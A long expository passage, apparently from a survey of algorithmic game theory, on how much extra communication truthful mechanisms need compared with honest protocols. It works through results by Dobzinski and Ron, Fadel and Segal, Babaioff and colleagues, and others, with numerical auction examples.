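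If L = 4 and b = 1011, the price differences are about 2, 0, 8 and 16. By the taxation principle, each outcome needs a single price, so these differences add up along the whole string. If outcome 1 is free, outcomes 2 to 5 cost about 2, 2, 10 and 26. It is therefore not enough for Bob to reveal bᵢ and charge Alice only for the step from outcome i to outcome i + 1. Alice would then pay 2 for outcome 2 if her position were 1 but nothing if it were 2, so from position 1 she could claim position 2 and get outcome 2 for free.

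The price of 26 for outcome 5 encodes all of Bob's type. In binary it is 11010, which is the string 1011 written backwards with a 0 at the end. Each of the four steps may be off by ε = 1/16, so the true price may differ from 26 by up to 1/4. The sums for two different strings differ by at least 2, so the price still identifies the string.

To prove the lower bound, suppose a truthful protocol needs at most c bits and is run twice with the same Bob. In the first run, Alice is Low A at position 1 and always gets outcome 1. In the second, she is High B at position L and always gets outcome L + 1. The difference between her two payments identifies Bob's string. There are 2ᴸ strings and at most 2ᶜ · 2ᶜ pairs of leaves, so c is at least L/2. So for a string of a million bits, a truthful protocol needs at least 500,000 bits, compared with 23 for honest participants. Such a protocol doesn't need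 much more than L bits, because Bob can send Alice's price after they have found the outcome. In asymptotic notation, CC(f) is O(log L) (at most proportional to log L) and CC_EPIC(f) is Θ(L) (proportional to L).

### When a type is a single number

Dobzinski and Ron's rule for two participants also has long prices, but Alice's type is a single number r. Her value for outcome a is r · w(a), where w(a) is a *weight* that everyone knows. When a single object is for sale, for example, the weight is 1 if Alice gets it and 0 if she doesn't.

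A rule for such types has truthful payments if and only if it is *monotone*, which means that a higher r never gives Alice an outcome with a lower weight. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 what these payments must be. If r can be any number from 0 up to some limit, and Alice pays nothing when r is 0, then she must pay

p(r) = r · w(f(r)) − ∫₀ʳ w(f(z)) dz,

where f(z) is the outcome that the rule would choose if Alice's number were z and everyone else's type stayed the same.

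The formula follows from comparing types that are close together. Let U(r) be Alice's gain from being honest when her number is r. If her number is r + δ and she pretends it is r, she gains U(r) + δ · w(f(r)), so U(r + δ) must be at least this large. If her number is r and she pretends it is r + δ, she gains U(r + δ) − δ · w(f(r + δ)), so U(r) must be at least this large. As δ shrinks, the two conditions imply that U grows at the rate w(f(r)). Since U(0) is 0, U(r) equals the integral in the formula, and Alice's payment is her value minus this gain.

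In the second-price auction where Bob's value is 4, the weight w(f(z)) is 0 for z below 4 and 1 for z above 4. If Alice's value is 7, the integral is 3 and she pays 7 − 3 = 4. When the outcome improves in several steps as r rises, Alice pays, for each step, the increase in weight times the value of r at which the step occurs.

Alice's outcome depends only on what the rule chooses at her actual number, but her payment also depends on what it chooses at every lower number. Dobzinski and Ron let Bob's type determine where the outcome changes, in as many ways as possible. For a whole number k, the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ, and Alice's number r lies between 0 and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Bob's type divides the whole numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 into 2ᵏ + 1 consecutive, nonempty blocks. The rule rounds r down to a whole number and chooses outcome 0 if the result is in the first block, outcome 1 if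 it is in the second, and so on. Outcome i has weight (2ᵏ + 1)⁴ⁱᵏ − 1. Bob is indifferent between the outcomes, so he never pays anything.

The smallest case is k = 1. The three outcomes have weights 0, 80 and 6,560, and there are three ways to divide the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 into three blocks.

| Blocks set by Bob's type | Outcome for 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Alice's price for outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1}, {2}, {3} | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 19,600 |
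| {0}, {1, 2}, {3} | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 19,520 |
| {0}, {1}, {2, 3} | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 13,040 |

In the first row, the weight rises by 80 when r reaches 2 and by 6,480 when r reaches 3, so the price is 2 · 80 + 3 · 6,480 = 19,600. If r is 3, Alice gets outcome 2 in all three rows, but she pays a different amount in each.

The same holds for every k. The highest value of r always leads to the highest outcome, and each of Bob's types gives that outcome a different price. The prices differ because the weights grow so quickly that a difference at one outcome outweighs all differences at lower outcomes, as a higher digit of a number outweighs all the lower digits. Bob has as many types as there are ways to choose 2ᵏ things from 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. This number is 3, 35, 6,435 and 300,540,195 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it exceeds 2 to the power 2ᵏ for all k ≥ 2.

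Honest participants can compute the outcome with 2k + 2 bits, which is at most 3k when k is 2 or more. Alice sends her rounded number in k + 1 bits, and Bob sends the outcome in another k + 1. But a protocol that computes Myerson's payment needs a separate leaf for each of Bob's types, and therefore at least about 2ᵏ bits.

A truthful mechanism could also charge Alice something when r is 0, which Myerson's formula rules out. But participants could run such a mechanism twice, first with Alice's actual number and then with 0, and subtract the second payment from the first. The difference is Myerson's payment, so such a mechanism still needs at least half as many bits, 2ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 20, that is at least 524,288 bits instead of 42.

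The subtraction introduces only a factor of two because the proof needs only one participant's payment. The proof in Not-Too-Far uses the payments of all n participants. Correcting each payment this way would take n + 1 runs, which would cancel the factor of n that Babaioff and colleagues had gained.

### Counting the possible prices

Both two-party rules have an enormous number of possible prices. Dobzinski and Ron prove that this is the only way to get an exponential overhead with two participants. Take the payments that the shortest truthful protocol uses, and let P be the largest number of different prices that either participant can face for a single outcome. Then

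(CC(f) + log₂ P)/2 ≤ CC_EPIC(f) ≤ CC(f) + 2 log₂ P.

The lower bound holds because a truthful protocol needs at least CC(f) bits to find the outcome and at least log₂ P bits to have a separate leaf for each price. It therefore needs at least the average of the two. For the upper bound, suppose Alice and Bob have found the outcome. By the taxation principle, each player's price then depends only on the other's type, so each knows the price the other has to pay and can send it in log₂ P bits.

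If no outcome has more than a thousand possible prices for either participant, the overhead is at most 20 bits, however complicated the rule is. The overhead can be exponential only if log₂ P is exponential in CC(f), which requires a doubly exponential number of prices. The string rule meets this condition because its outcome takes about log₂ L bits to compute, while the last outcome has at least 2ᴸ possible prices relative to the first.

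### Few prices, but nobody knows which one applies

With three participants, payments can be hard to compute even when they take few bits to write down. In the two-party argument, Bob knows Alice's price as soon as he knows the outcome. But if her price depends on both Bob's type and Charlie's, it may be that neither Bob nor Charlie knows it.

Dobzinski and Ron use this idea in a rule for Alice, Bob and Charlie. The outcome is a whole number from 0 to k. Bob and Charlie don't care about the outcome, and each holds a string of k bits, with positions numbered from 0 to k − 1. Alice's type is a number r between 0 and k − 1, and she values outcome a at r · a. Let j be r rounded down to a whole number. The outcome is j + 1 if Bob and Charlie both have a 1 at position j, and j otherwise. The rule is monotone for Alice because moving to the next position raises j by 1, which makes up for the added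 1 that the outcome might lose.

Alice can send j in about log₂ k bits, and Bob and Charlie can each reply with the bit at that position, so computing the outcome takes about log₂ k + 2 bits. But Alice's payment also depends on all the lower positions, because each one where both strings have a 1 increases the integral in Myerson's formula.

For k = 4, suppose that r is 3, Bob's string is 1010 and Charlie's is 1100. Both strings have a 1 at position 0 and at no other position. The rule would choose outcome 1 for r = 0, outcome 1 for r = 1 and outcome 2 for r = 2, and it chooses outcome 3 for r = 3. Alice's payment is

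p(3) = 3 · 3 − (1 + 1 + 2) = 5.

If Charlie's string were 0100 instead, the outcome would still be 3, but the strings would no longer share a 1. The sum in brackets would be 0 + 1 + 2, and Alice would pay 6. In general, if r is 3 and the strings don't share a 1 at position 3, Alice pays 6 minus the number of positions where they do share a 1.

Bob and Charlie could solve Disjointness by computing Alice's payment. Each starts with a string of k − 1 bits and adds a 0 at the end, and Alice's number is k − 1. Her payment is then k(k − 1)/2 if the strings have no position where both have a 1, and less otherwise. Disjointness for strings of this length takes at least k − 1 bits of communication. A truthful mechanism may also charge Alice when r is 0, and correcting for this takes two runs of the protocol, so a truthful protocol needs at least (k − 1)/2 bits. This is Ω(k), or at least proportional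 to k, whereas computing the outcome alone takes Θ(log k) bits.

There are at most 2k + 2 possible prices for each outcome. If the strings have a million bits, the participants can find the outcome with 22 bits, and 21 bits are enough to write down Alice's price once somebody knows it. But finding the price takes about half a million bits. The two-party formula would allow an overhead of only a few dozen bits here, so it does not extend to three participants.

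Dobzinski and Ron also show that finding the whole menu can be exponentially harder than running a truthful mechanism, which has to find only the price of the chosen outcome. Even deciding whether an outcome is on the menu can be this hard. Suppose Alice holds a position, Bob and Charlie each hold a k-bit string, and the outcome is "yes" if both strings have a 1 at Alice's position and "no" otherwise. Nobody cares about the outcome, so the mechanism is truthful without payments and takes about log₂ k + 2 bits. But "yes" is on Alice's menu only if both strings have a 1 at the same position somewhere, and Bob and Charlie have to solve Disjointness to check this.

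### Rules that maximize welfare

Bob doesn't care about the outcome under any of these rules, and the outcomes follow an arbitrary table, so someone who runs real auctions might object that nobody would want to use them. Dobzinski and Ron describe their own functions as "quite contrived". But in the two-party constructions, changing Bob's values can make the same rule maximize welfare.

The change makes each outcome cost Bob as much as Alice has to pay for it. Welfare is then Alice's value minus her price. A truthful mechanism already gives Alice the outcome that maximizes this difference, so the same outcome rule maximizes welfare.

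Rubinstein and colleagues modify their string rule in this way. With b = 1011, one can think of Alice as ordering one of five versions of a product from Bob, who can make them at costs of 0, 2, 2, 10 and 26. She is interested in only two neighboring versions. They can find the version with the highest welfare by having Alice send her type in four bits and Bob reply with one. Alice's types are the same as before, so the argument about her price differences still holds, and a truthful protocol still needs a number of bits proportional to L. Bob now needs a payment too, but this requires no extra communication, because he receives Alice's value for the chosen version, which he knows from her type.

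Dobzinski and Ron turn their two-party rule into an auction of m = 2ᵏ identical items. Outcome i means that Alice gets i items and Bob gets the other m − i. Alice's value for i items is r times the weight of outcome i. Bob's value for i items is Alice's original price for all m items minus her original price for m − i items.

With two items, Alice values one item at 80r and both at 6,560r. Each of Bob's three types from the earlier table becomes a valuation.

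| Bob's type | Value of one item | Value of both items |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1}, {2}, {3} | 19,440 | 19,600 |
| {0}, {1, 2}, {3} | 19,440 | 19,520 |
| {0}, {1}, {2, 3} | 12,960 | 13,040 |

Suppose r is 2.5, so Alice values one item at 200 and both at 16,400. If Bob has the first type, welfare is 19,600 when he gets both items, 19,640 when each gets one and 16,400 when Alice gets both, so each should get one. If Bob has the third type, the figures are 13,040, 13,160 and 16,400, so Alice should get both. Alice only has to send the number 2 for Bob to work out the best allocation.

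In an auction like this, several allocations can have the same welfare. If r is exactly 2 and Bob has the first type, welfare is 19,600 whether Alice gets one item or none. A designer could break ties in a way that makes the payments easier to compute, so a lower bound must hold for every way of breaking them.

Dobzinski and Ron deal with this by giving Alice one more possible type, which values all m items together at more than Bob ever could and any smaller number at nothing. Every welfare-maximizing rule gives this type all the items. If Alice pays nothing when r is 0, she must pay Bob's value for all m items when she has this type. That value is different for each of Bob's types, so the payment identifies his type however the rule breaks ties. In the example with two items, she would pay 19,600, 19,520 or 13,040.

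Honest bidders can thus find the best allocation with O(log m) bits, while every truthful mechanism that always reaches the highest welfare needs Ω(m) bits. For about a million items (k = 20), honest bidders need 43 bits, including one for Alice to say whether she has the extra type, while such a mechanism needs at least half a million. A truthful mechanism that uses less communication must sometimes fall short of the highest welfare, but the theorem gives no minimum size for the loss, which could be tiny.

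Maximizing welfare is a natural goal, but the bidders in this auction have very unusual values. With four items, Alice values one item at 390,624r and all four at about 2.3 · 10²² times r. With more items, the number of digits in her values grows faster than the number of items. Rubinstein and colleagues explain that a welfare-maximizing rule can have a large overhead only if values are this precise, because bidders whose values have few digits could report what the chosen outcome is worth to them. Bob's type must also be long, since otherwise both bidders could send their types in full.

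## When truthful payments are cheap to compute

Every rule in the previous section with an exponential overhead has a number of outcomes exponential in CC(f), and the two-party ones also have values with an enormous number of digits. Computing payments takes much less communication when values have few digits or there are few outcomes. If the mechanism may toss coins, computing payments can take little communication even when neither condition holds.

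### Values with few digits

Fadel and Segal show that a rule that maximizes welfare has an overhead of at most nγ bits when there are n participants and each value has a precision of γ bits. The participants run the honest protocol, and then each reports their value for the chosen outcome. The mechanism pays each participant the sum of the others' reports. As with VCG payments, everyone then wants welfare to be as high as possible. Nobody gains by lying in the final report, because it affects only what the others receive. For ten bidders with 20-bit values, this adds at most 200 bits, regardless of the number of items.

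The drawback is that the mechanism pays the participants. If three bidders value the chosen outcome at 5, 3 and 2, they receive 5, 7 and 8, a total of 20 for an outcome worth 10. Babaioff and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings. VCG payments avoid this problem by subtracting the welfare that the others could have reached without the participant, but calculating that amount means solving the problem again for each participant. If everyone's possible types include being indifferent between all outcomes, the participants can do this by running the honest protocol n more times, each time treating a different person as indifferent, and reporting their values for the results. The overhead then rises to at most n · CC(f) + n²γ bits.

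With only two participants, low precision keeps the overhead small for every rule that has truthful payments, even if the rule does not maximize welfare. Fadel and Segal prove a bound of 2(γ + 1) bits. They set the price of one outcome to zero, so that no other price needs to exceed the largest possible difference between two values, and round all prices down to a multiple of the smallest unit in which values come. The payments remain truthful after rounding. If a participant is willing to choose outcome a over outcome b, the difference in value is at least the difference in price. Rounding raises the price difference by less than one unit, and both the value difference and the rounded price difference are whole numbers of units, so the rounded price difference still cannot exceed the value difference. Once the participants have found the outcome, each sends the other's rounded price, which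 takes γ bits plus one for its sign.

For example, suppose Bob owns 1,024 plots of land and Alice wants one of them. She values it at a whole number from 0 to 7, and losing a plot costs Bob a whole number from 0 to 7 that varies by plot. So γ is 3, and Bob's type takes 3,072 bits to describe. The town council favors Alice and wants her to get the plot if twice her value is at least Bob's cost. Honest participants need at most 14 bits, because Alice can name the plot in ten bits and her value in three, and Bob can reply with one.

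Say Alice's value is 5 and Bob's cost is 7, so she gets the plot. Half of Bob's cost, 3.5, is a truthful price for her, because she should get the plot if her value is 4 or more and not if it is 3 or less. Rounding the price down to 3 also works, since she would be indifferent at a value of 3. Bob receives 7, which covers any cost he might have, and the council has to cover the difference of 4. Each amount takes four bits to send, so the truthful protocol needs 22 bits in total.

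This bound is compatible with the exponential gaps in the previous section because γ is exponential in CC(f) in the two-party rules, and nobody knows Alice's price in the three-party rule.

### Selling an object or building a bridge

For two classic problems, Babaioff and colleagues prove that truthfulness multiplies the communication by a small constant, regardless of the number of participants or the number of digits in their values. In a single-object auction, the bidders run the honest protocol to find the highest bidder, then run it again without that bidder to find the second-highest, who announces their value in k bits. This takes 2 · CC(f) + k bits. Since finding the winner alone takes at least k bits, the total is at most 3 · CC(f).

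The other problem is whether to build a bridge that costs C. The bridge should be built if the participants' values add up to at least C, and each participant then pays C minus the sum of the others' values. Computing both the decision and the payments takes about three times as many bits as computing the decision alone. Some extra communication is unavoidable if nobody pays when there is no bridge. With two participants, each payment determines the other's value, and if C is just below 1, more than 2²ᵏ⁻¹ pairs of k-digit values lead to a bridge. The payments therefore take at least 2k − 1 bits, while the decision takes at most k + 1. For 20-digit values, the payments take at least 39 bits and the decision at most 21.

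### Single numbers and the freedom to change the rule

Fadel and Segal also prove a bound for getting within ε of the highest welfare when each participant's type is a single number. They start from an honest protocol of c bits and, for each leaf, note the smallest and largest numbers with which a participant can reach it. Since there are at most 2ᶜ leaves, these endpoints divide each participant's possible numbers into at most 2 · 2ᶜ intervals. In the new protocol, all n participants simultaneously name the interval that contains their number, which takes c + 1 bits each and n(c + 1) bits in total.

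The mechanism then looks for a leaf whose ranges contain everyone's numbers and chooses that leaf's outcome. The difference in welfare between two outcomes changes linearly with each participant's number, so an outcome that is within ε of the best at both ends of a range is within ε everywhere in between. Since the protocol is simultaneous, it can use the payments from the proof of the exponential upper bound, provided that truthful payments exist for the new rule. When ε is zero, VCG payments meet this condition. When ε is positive, the choice among suitable leaves must also be monotone, which the short published proof assumes without justification.

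The new protocol may compute a different rule from the original one. The numbers that lead to a leaf in the original protocol can have gaps between them, which the new protocol fills. This is harmless if any outcome with high enough welfare will do, but not if the rule is fixed. In the rule of Dobzinski and Ron that divides Alice's numbers into blocks, Bob's type is also a single number, which serves as a code for the blocks. Two of his numbers may lead to the same outcome while a number between them leads to another. Maximizing welfare would not require him to send anything, because he is indifferent between the outcomes and Alice always values the last one most. Their auction of identical items does maximize welfare, but Bob's type in that auction is a list of values that no single number can scale up or down. The linear bound therefore applies to neither of these exponential gaps in communication.

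### Searching for the price

Dobzinski and Ron consider a fixed rule f under which each participant either wins or loses, in a setting where each values winning at a single number. They give a truthful protocol whose length is at most proportional to n · CC(f)². A winner pays a *threshold* determined by the other participants' types. The participant wins if their number is above the threshold and loses if it is below.

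Let t₁ < t₂ < … be Alice's possible thresholds. For each threshold, choose types for the others that produce it and a number for Alice that is high enough to win but below the next threshold. If the cases for t₁ and t₂ shared a leaf, Alice would also win with her number from the t₁ case against the others' types from the t₂ case. But that number is below t₂, so she should lose. The same argument applies to any two thresholds, so each has its own leaf, and Alice has at most about 2 to the power CC(f) possible thresholds.

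The participants find Alice's threshold in the list by binary search. They run the honest protocol with a number from the middle of the list in place of Alice's, while someone else sends the messages she would send. If she would win with that number, her threshold is in the lower half of the list, and otherwise it is in the upper half. About CC(f) such tests are enough. Each takes up to two runs, because Alice may win or lose when her number is exactly at the threshold. If honest participants need 20 bits, the search takes about 800 bits per participant, while the general upper bound is more than a million.

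With more outcomes, the price depends on the threshold for each one, so the participants repeat the search and the bound grows by a factor of the number of outcomes. The rule with blocks shows that some such factor is necessary, because it has 2ᵏ thresholds and Alice's price depends on all of them. The bound also has to include CC(f), as well as n and the number of outcomes. If the rule is Disjointness for k-bit strings and Alice and Bob don't care about the answer, there are only two outcomes and no payments, but CC(f) is still at least k.

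When types are more complicated than a single number, they do not lie on a line that can be searched. Dobzinski and Ron still prove a bound polynomial in n, CC(f) and the number of outcomes, provided that payments are unique up to an amount that depends only on the others' types. Their proof starts with an imaginary outsider who knows all the types and wants to convince the participants of Alice's price.

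If one of Alice's possible types gets outcome a when b is also on the menu, then the price of a minus the price of b is at most that type's value for a minus its value for b. For each ordered pair of outcomes, the outsider picks a type that makes this limit tight enough that, when payments are unique, all the limits together allow only one price list once one price is set to zero. Describing a type may take too many bits, so the outsider instead names the leaf it leads to, which takes CC(f) bits. If there are ten outcomes and CC(f) is 20, the outsider names at most 90 leaves for the ordered pairs, ten to show which outcomes are on the menu, and one to identify the outcome whose price is zero. That is at most 101 leaves of 20 bits each, or 2,020 bits.

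The participants can replace the outsider with a polynomial increase in communication. A proof that the price is 5 and a proof that it is not 5 can never both fit the same types, so they must conflict for at least one participant, whose type cannot fit both. In each round, a participant announces a proof for one answer that fits their own type and conflicts with many of the remaining proofs for the other answer. Everyone then discards the proofs it rules out. Each announcement removes at least 1/n of the remaining proofs for that other answer, so the search ends quickly.

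### Payments that are right on average

In Myerson's formula, Alice's payment is her value for the outcome minus an integral over all lower numbers she might have had. Computing the integral exactly can take exponential communication, but estimating it takes only one random point. If Alice's number is r, someone else draws z uniformly at random between 0 and r, and the participants run the honest protocol again with z in place of r. Alice pays r times the weight of the actual outcome, minus r times the weight of the outcome for z. On average, this equals Myerson's payment.

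In the smallest version of the rule with blocks, the weights of the three outcomes are 0, 80 and 6,560. Suppose Bob's blocks are {0, 1}, {2} and {3}, and r is 3. Alice gets the last outcome, and her exact price for it is 19,600. With probability 2/3, z is below 2 and she pays 3 · 6,560 = 19,680. Otherwise she pays 3 · (6,560 − 80) = 19,440. Her average payment is therefore the exact price, 19,600. In the version with about a million outcomes (k = 20), the two runs take 84 bits, while a deterministic truthful protocol takes at least 524,288.

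Dobzinski and Ron prove that a truthful-in-expectation protocol needs at most (n + 1) · CC(f) bits, which covers one run for the outcome and one for each participant's payment. Alice's exact number might be too long to send, so the calculation uses a representative number that the participants have agreed on for each leaf. As in the proof of the exponential upper bound, this substitution does not change her price.

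The bound holds when types are single numbers from 0 up to some limit, or from a finite set of nonnegative numbers. It also holds for richer types if shrinking all of a participant's values by the same factor always gives another possible type. Every class of combinatorial valuations introduced earlier has this property if values can be any real numbers. For types with this property, the mechanism draws the factor at random. The bound also extends to convex sets of types, in which any weighted average of two possible types is also a possible type.

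Alice's types in the string rule of Rubinstein and colleagues are not convex, but a similar trick works because her price is a sum. For the string 1011, outcome 5 costs 2 + 0 + 8 + 16 = 26. Bob can pick one of the four terms at random and charge her four times that term, so she still pays 26 on average.

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) credits Segal with a method that needs only two runs instead of n + 1. The mechanism picks one participant at random, uses the second run to draw a payment for that participant alone, and multiplies it by n. In Not-Too-Far with ten participants and 1,000-digit values, this takes about 2,000 bits, compared with at least 9,990 for exact payments when losers pay nothing.

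These savings expose bidders to risk. Suppose Alice values a painting at 7 and Bob values it at 4. With a separate run for each payment, Alice pays 7 if z is below 4, which happens with probability 4/7, and otherwise gets the painting for nothing. Her average payment is 4, as in a second-price auction, and it would be 4 for any bid above 4. If she disliked risk and knew Bob's bid, she would therefore bid 4.01 for a nearly certain gain of about 3. With Segal's method she might even pay 14 for a painting worth 7 to her. The draw must also stay secret until the bids are in. If Alice learned in advance that z would be nine tenths of her bid, she could bid 5 and get the painting for free, even if it were worth only 2 to her.

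Sometimes a second run is impossible. For example, a website that has shown a visitor one advertisement cannot find out whether the same visitor would have clicked on another. For these cases, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins devised a mechanism that runs the rule only once. It leaves each bid unchanged with probability 1 − μ and otherwise replaces it with a random lower one. Participants pay their full bid for what they get, but those whose bids were lowered also receive a rebate of 1/μ times that amount. Lowering bids changes the rule, and the payments have to fit the changed rule. To make them fit, the mechanism treats a lowered bid like any other bid, which it may lower again.

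If μ is 0.01 and Bob's bid of 4 stays unchanged, Alice pays 7 with probability 99%. With probability 0.43%, the mechanism lowers her bid but she still wins the painting and receives 693 in cash. Otherwise she gets nothing and pays nothing. Her average payment is about 3.98. An honest participant never loses money, and for positive types, expected welfare is at most about 0.5% below the optimum. However, the auctioneer occasionally has to pay out a large sum, which is easier to bear for someone who runs many independent auctions.

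Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins conclude that their mechanism has no communication overhead if small errors in the outcome are acceptable. However, the mechanism first collects every bid in full, which in Not-Too-Far would take about as many bits as computing exact payments. It runs the rule fewer times but doesn't necessarily reduce communication.

A smaller μ makes errors rarer but the rebates larger. Wilkens and Sivan (2010), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, prove that no other way of running the rule only once offers a better worst-case trade-off between loss and risk. The result holds whether one measures loss in welfare or revenue, and risk by the variance of payments or the largest payment. They also construct a mechanism of this kind for welfare-maximizing rules when types are more complicated than single numbers, and prove that its trade-off is optimal too.

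## Hiding information from a participant who could exploit it

Under Bayesian truthfulness, the overhead comes from hiding information. Fadel and Segal show that payments never need extra bits if types are independent. But each message that participants hear may show them how to manipulate the outcome. To prevent this, a protocol may have to make them speak before they know which part of their information matters, which forces them to say much more.

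### Why payments need no extra bits

Suppose a Bayesian truthful protocol continues after the outcome is settled, and Alice sends a last bit that affects only the payments. Fadel and Segal prove that the designer can drop this bit and give everyone else the average of the two payments they might have received. If Alice knows exactly which point the protocol has reached, her two payments must be equal, since otherwise she would always send the bit that gave her the larger payment.

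If Alice doesn't know which point the protocol has reached, her payments for sending a 0 and a 1 may differ. Suppose she could be at either of two equally likely points. At the first, the outcome is settled, and she receives 4 for sending a 0 and 10 for sending a 1, while at the second, her bit still affects the outcome. The designer can end the protocol at the first point and pay her 4 there, then add 6 to whatever she receives for sending a 1 at the second. Each bit pays her the same on average as before, so her incentives don't change. If types are independent, repeating this step removes every bit that serves only to set payments.

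### How hearing a message creates new ways to lie

Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012), in *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, illustrate the problem with a small protocol. Alice can produce a good at a cost of 0, 1 or 2 per unit, all equally likely, and Bob's type is a single bit. Alice first says whether her cost is 0. If it isn't, Bob announces his bit, and Alice then says whether her cost is 1 or 2. Suppose the rule assigns her these quantities:

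| Alice's cost per unit | Quantity if Bob's bit is 0 | Quantity if Bob's bit is 1 | Average quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Alice reports her cost without hearing Bob's bit, some payments make honesty best for her, because the average quantity she produces falls as her cost rises. If she hears the bit first, no payments can make honesty best for her. Suppose the bit is 1. If her cost is 1 per unit, she must prefer producing two units to producing four, so the extra pay for the last two units can be at most 2. If her cost is 2 per unit, she must prefer producing four, so that same extra pay must be at least 4.

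Alice has eight possible plans in this protocol but only three types. One of the unused plans is to claim a cost of 1 if Bob announces 0 and 2 if he announces 1. Mookherjee and Tsumagari credit Van Zandt (2007) with the observation that such plans are harmless under ex-post truthfulness. They also show that, when types are single numbers, as here, Bayesian truthful payments exist exactly when a higher cost never leads to a higher expected quantity, given what the participant has heard before speaking.

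Hiding Bob's bit doesn't increase the maximum communication in this example. Alice can state her cost in full before he speaks, and the protocol still takes at most three bits.

### The Expert and the Manager

Fadel and Segal's main example is a rule for which hiding information requires exponentially more communication. A Manager wants to achieve one of k goals, each of which requires a different one of k possible actions. Only the Expert knows which action achieves which goal. The Expert also privately values each action at some number between 0 and 1. The rule is to take the action that achieves the Manager's goal. Every goal is equally likely, and so is every way of matching actions to goals. The Expert's values are also random, and all of these are independent. The Manager has no reason to lie, because Fadel and Segal assume that the Manager's utility is always zero. Payments cannot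 depend on whether the action worked, since the Manager may find that out only after the mechanism has ended.

Suppose a factory has four machines, and one needs a new part. Four suppliers each make the part for a different machine. The manager knows which machine has failed, and an engineer knows which supplier serves which machine. The engineer also prefers some suppliers to others for the order.

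If both are honest, the manager uses two bits to name the machine and the engineer uses two more to name the supplier. In general, this protocol takes 2 log₂ k bits, with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number.

A selfish engineer who knows which machine has failed will name whichever supplier they like best. Charging a different price for each supplier does not help, because the engineer would then choose the supplier with the highest value minus price, and the right supplier does not depend on the engineer's tastes. For the same reason, no payments can make this rule ex-post truthful, however long the protocol is.

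The engineer can instead report the whole list of machines and suppliers before the manager says anything. To the engineer, each machine is equally likely to have failed, so each supplier gets the order with probability 1/4 whatever list the engineer reports. Every report is therefore equally good for the engineer, including the honest one, which is enough to meet the definition of truthfulness without payments. There are 24 possible lists, so the report takes five bits, and the manager then uses two more to name the supplier.

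A compromise is also possible. The engineer first says which two suppliers serve machines 1 and 2, which takes three bits because there are six possible pairs. The manager says whether the failed machine is one of these two. The engineer then says which supplier in the relevant pair serves which machine, and the manager names the one that serves the failed machine. The whole exchange takes six bits. The engineer learns which pair of machines includes the failed one, but cannot exploit this. If the engineer has named suppliers C and D for machines 1 and 2, and one of these machines has failed, then C and D each get the order with probability 1/2, however the engineer matches them to the machines.

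The differences are much larger with 1,024 goals. Honest participants need 20 bits, while reporting the whole mapping from goals to actions takes 8,770. The compromise takes about 2,050 if the Expert and the Manager keep halving the set of possible goals in the same way. In each round, the Expert marks every remaining action with one bit to show which half of the goals it serves. Over all rounds, the Expert sends 1,024 + 512 + … + 2 = 2,046 bits, and the Manager adds one bit per round.

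### Why no short protocol works

Fadel and Segal prove that every Bayesian truthful protocol for this rule needs at least

½ · log₂ (k choose k/4)

bits, where "k choose k/4" is the number of ways to pick k/4 things out of k. This is about 0.41k when k is large. For 1,024 goals, it is 413 bits.

The proof begins by showing that payments cannot offset the Expert's preferences. Suppose the engineer hears that machine 1 or machine 2 has failed, but has not yet said which suppliers serve them. The right pair might be A and B or C and D. If the engineer values A at 0.9, B at 0.5, C at 0.2 and D at 0.4, reporting A and B brings an average value of 0.7, and reporting C and D brings 0.3. The engineer will report honestly in both cases only if they pay exactly 0.4 more on average for reporting A and B. If the difference were smaller, they would always report A and B, and if it were larger, always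 C and D.

An engineer who valued A at 0.8 would need a difference of 0.35. The Expert's values can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, so no finite number of bits can identify them. Whatever the Expert has said so far, the values still possible fill a region with positive volume. No single payment difference can fit all of them, because the values that fit any one difference form a slice with no volume. So the Expert must reveal which actions serve a set of goals before learning that the goal lies in that set. The compromise protocol satisfies this condition because the engineer names the pair before hearing that it matters.

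Fadel and Segal then show that the Expert will probably have to do this for a large set of goals. From the Expert's point of view, all k goals are possible at the start and only one remains at the end. Fadel and Segal follow the protocol from one of the Expert's turns to the next, counting the end as a final turn, and always take the branch that leaves the most goals possible. They stop at the last turn where at least k/2 goals remain. An actual run of the protocol reaches this turn whenever the Manager's goal is one of those remaining, which happens with probability at least 1/2.

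By the next turn, the Expert will know that the goal lies in one of several smaller sets, each with fewer than k/2 goals. The Expert does not yet know which set, so the message they send now must complete the information about the actions for all of them. One or more of these sets together contain between k/4 and k/2 goals. If no single set is that large, each has fewer than k/4 goals, and adding them up one at a time must give a total in this range.

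With 1,024 goals, the Expert therefore has to reveal, with probability at least 1/2, which actions serve some set of between 256 and 512 goals. Even for 256 goals, there are about 2⁸²⁶ equally likely answers, so when the Expert reveals one, the protocol ends at a leaf whose probability is at most about 2⁻⁸²⁶. By Shannon's information theory, the protocol uses at least 413 bits on average, which is half of 826. The maximum is at least about 825 bits, because the protocol needs at least half of 2⁸²⁶ leaves.

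The honest protocol's length is proportional to log k, and the truthful protocol's length is at least proportional to k, so the overhead is exponential. Rubinstein and colleagues describe this Bayesian separation as tight because the general upper bound on the overhead is also exponential.

### Rules that can be made ex-post truthful

The example depends on the Expert's rule having no ex-post truthful payments. Fadel and Segal prove that if a rule has such payments and types are independent, every protocol that computes the rule is Bayesian truthful with suitable payments. The Bayesian overhead is then zero, even if everyone hears every message.

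The payments can be built from any payment rule that makes f ex-post truthful. At each leaf, the mechanism charges each participant the average of what that rule would charge over all the types that lead to the leaf. By the taxation principle, a participant who deviates still gets some outcome from their menu and, on average, pays that outcome's menu price. The honest outcome is the best item on the menu for every combination of the others' types, so it is also best on average over whichever combinations are still possible given what the participant has heard.

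The three-bit auction in which Alice announces her value and Bob names the winner therefore doesn't need a fourth bit under Bayesian truthfulness. When Alice wins, she can pay the average of Bob's possible values below her announcement, weighted by their probability. If Bob's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, she pays 0.50, 1, 1.50 or 2, depending on her announcement. When Bob wins, he pays Alice's announced value.

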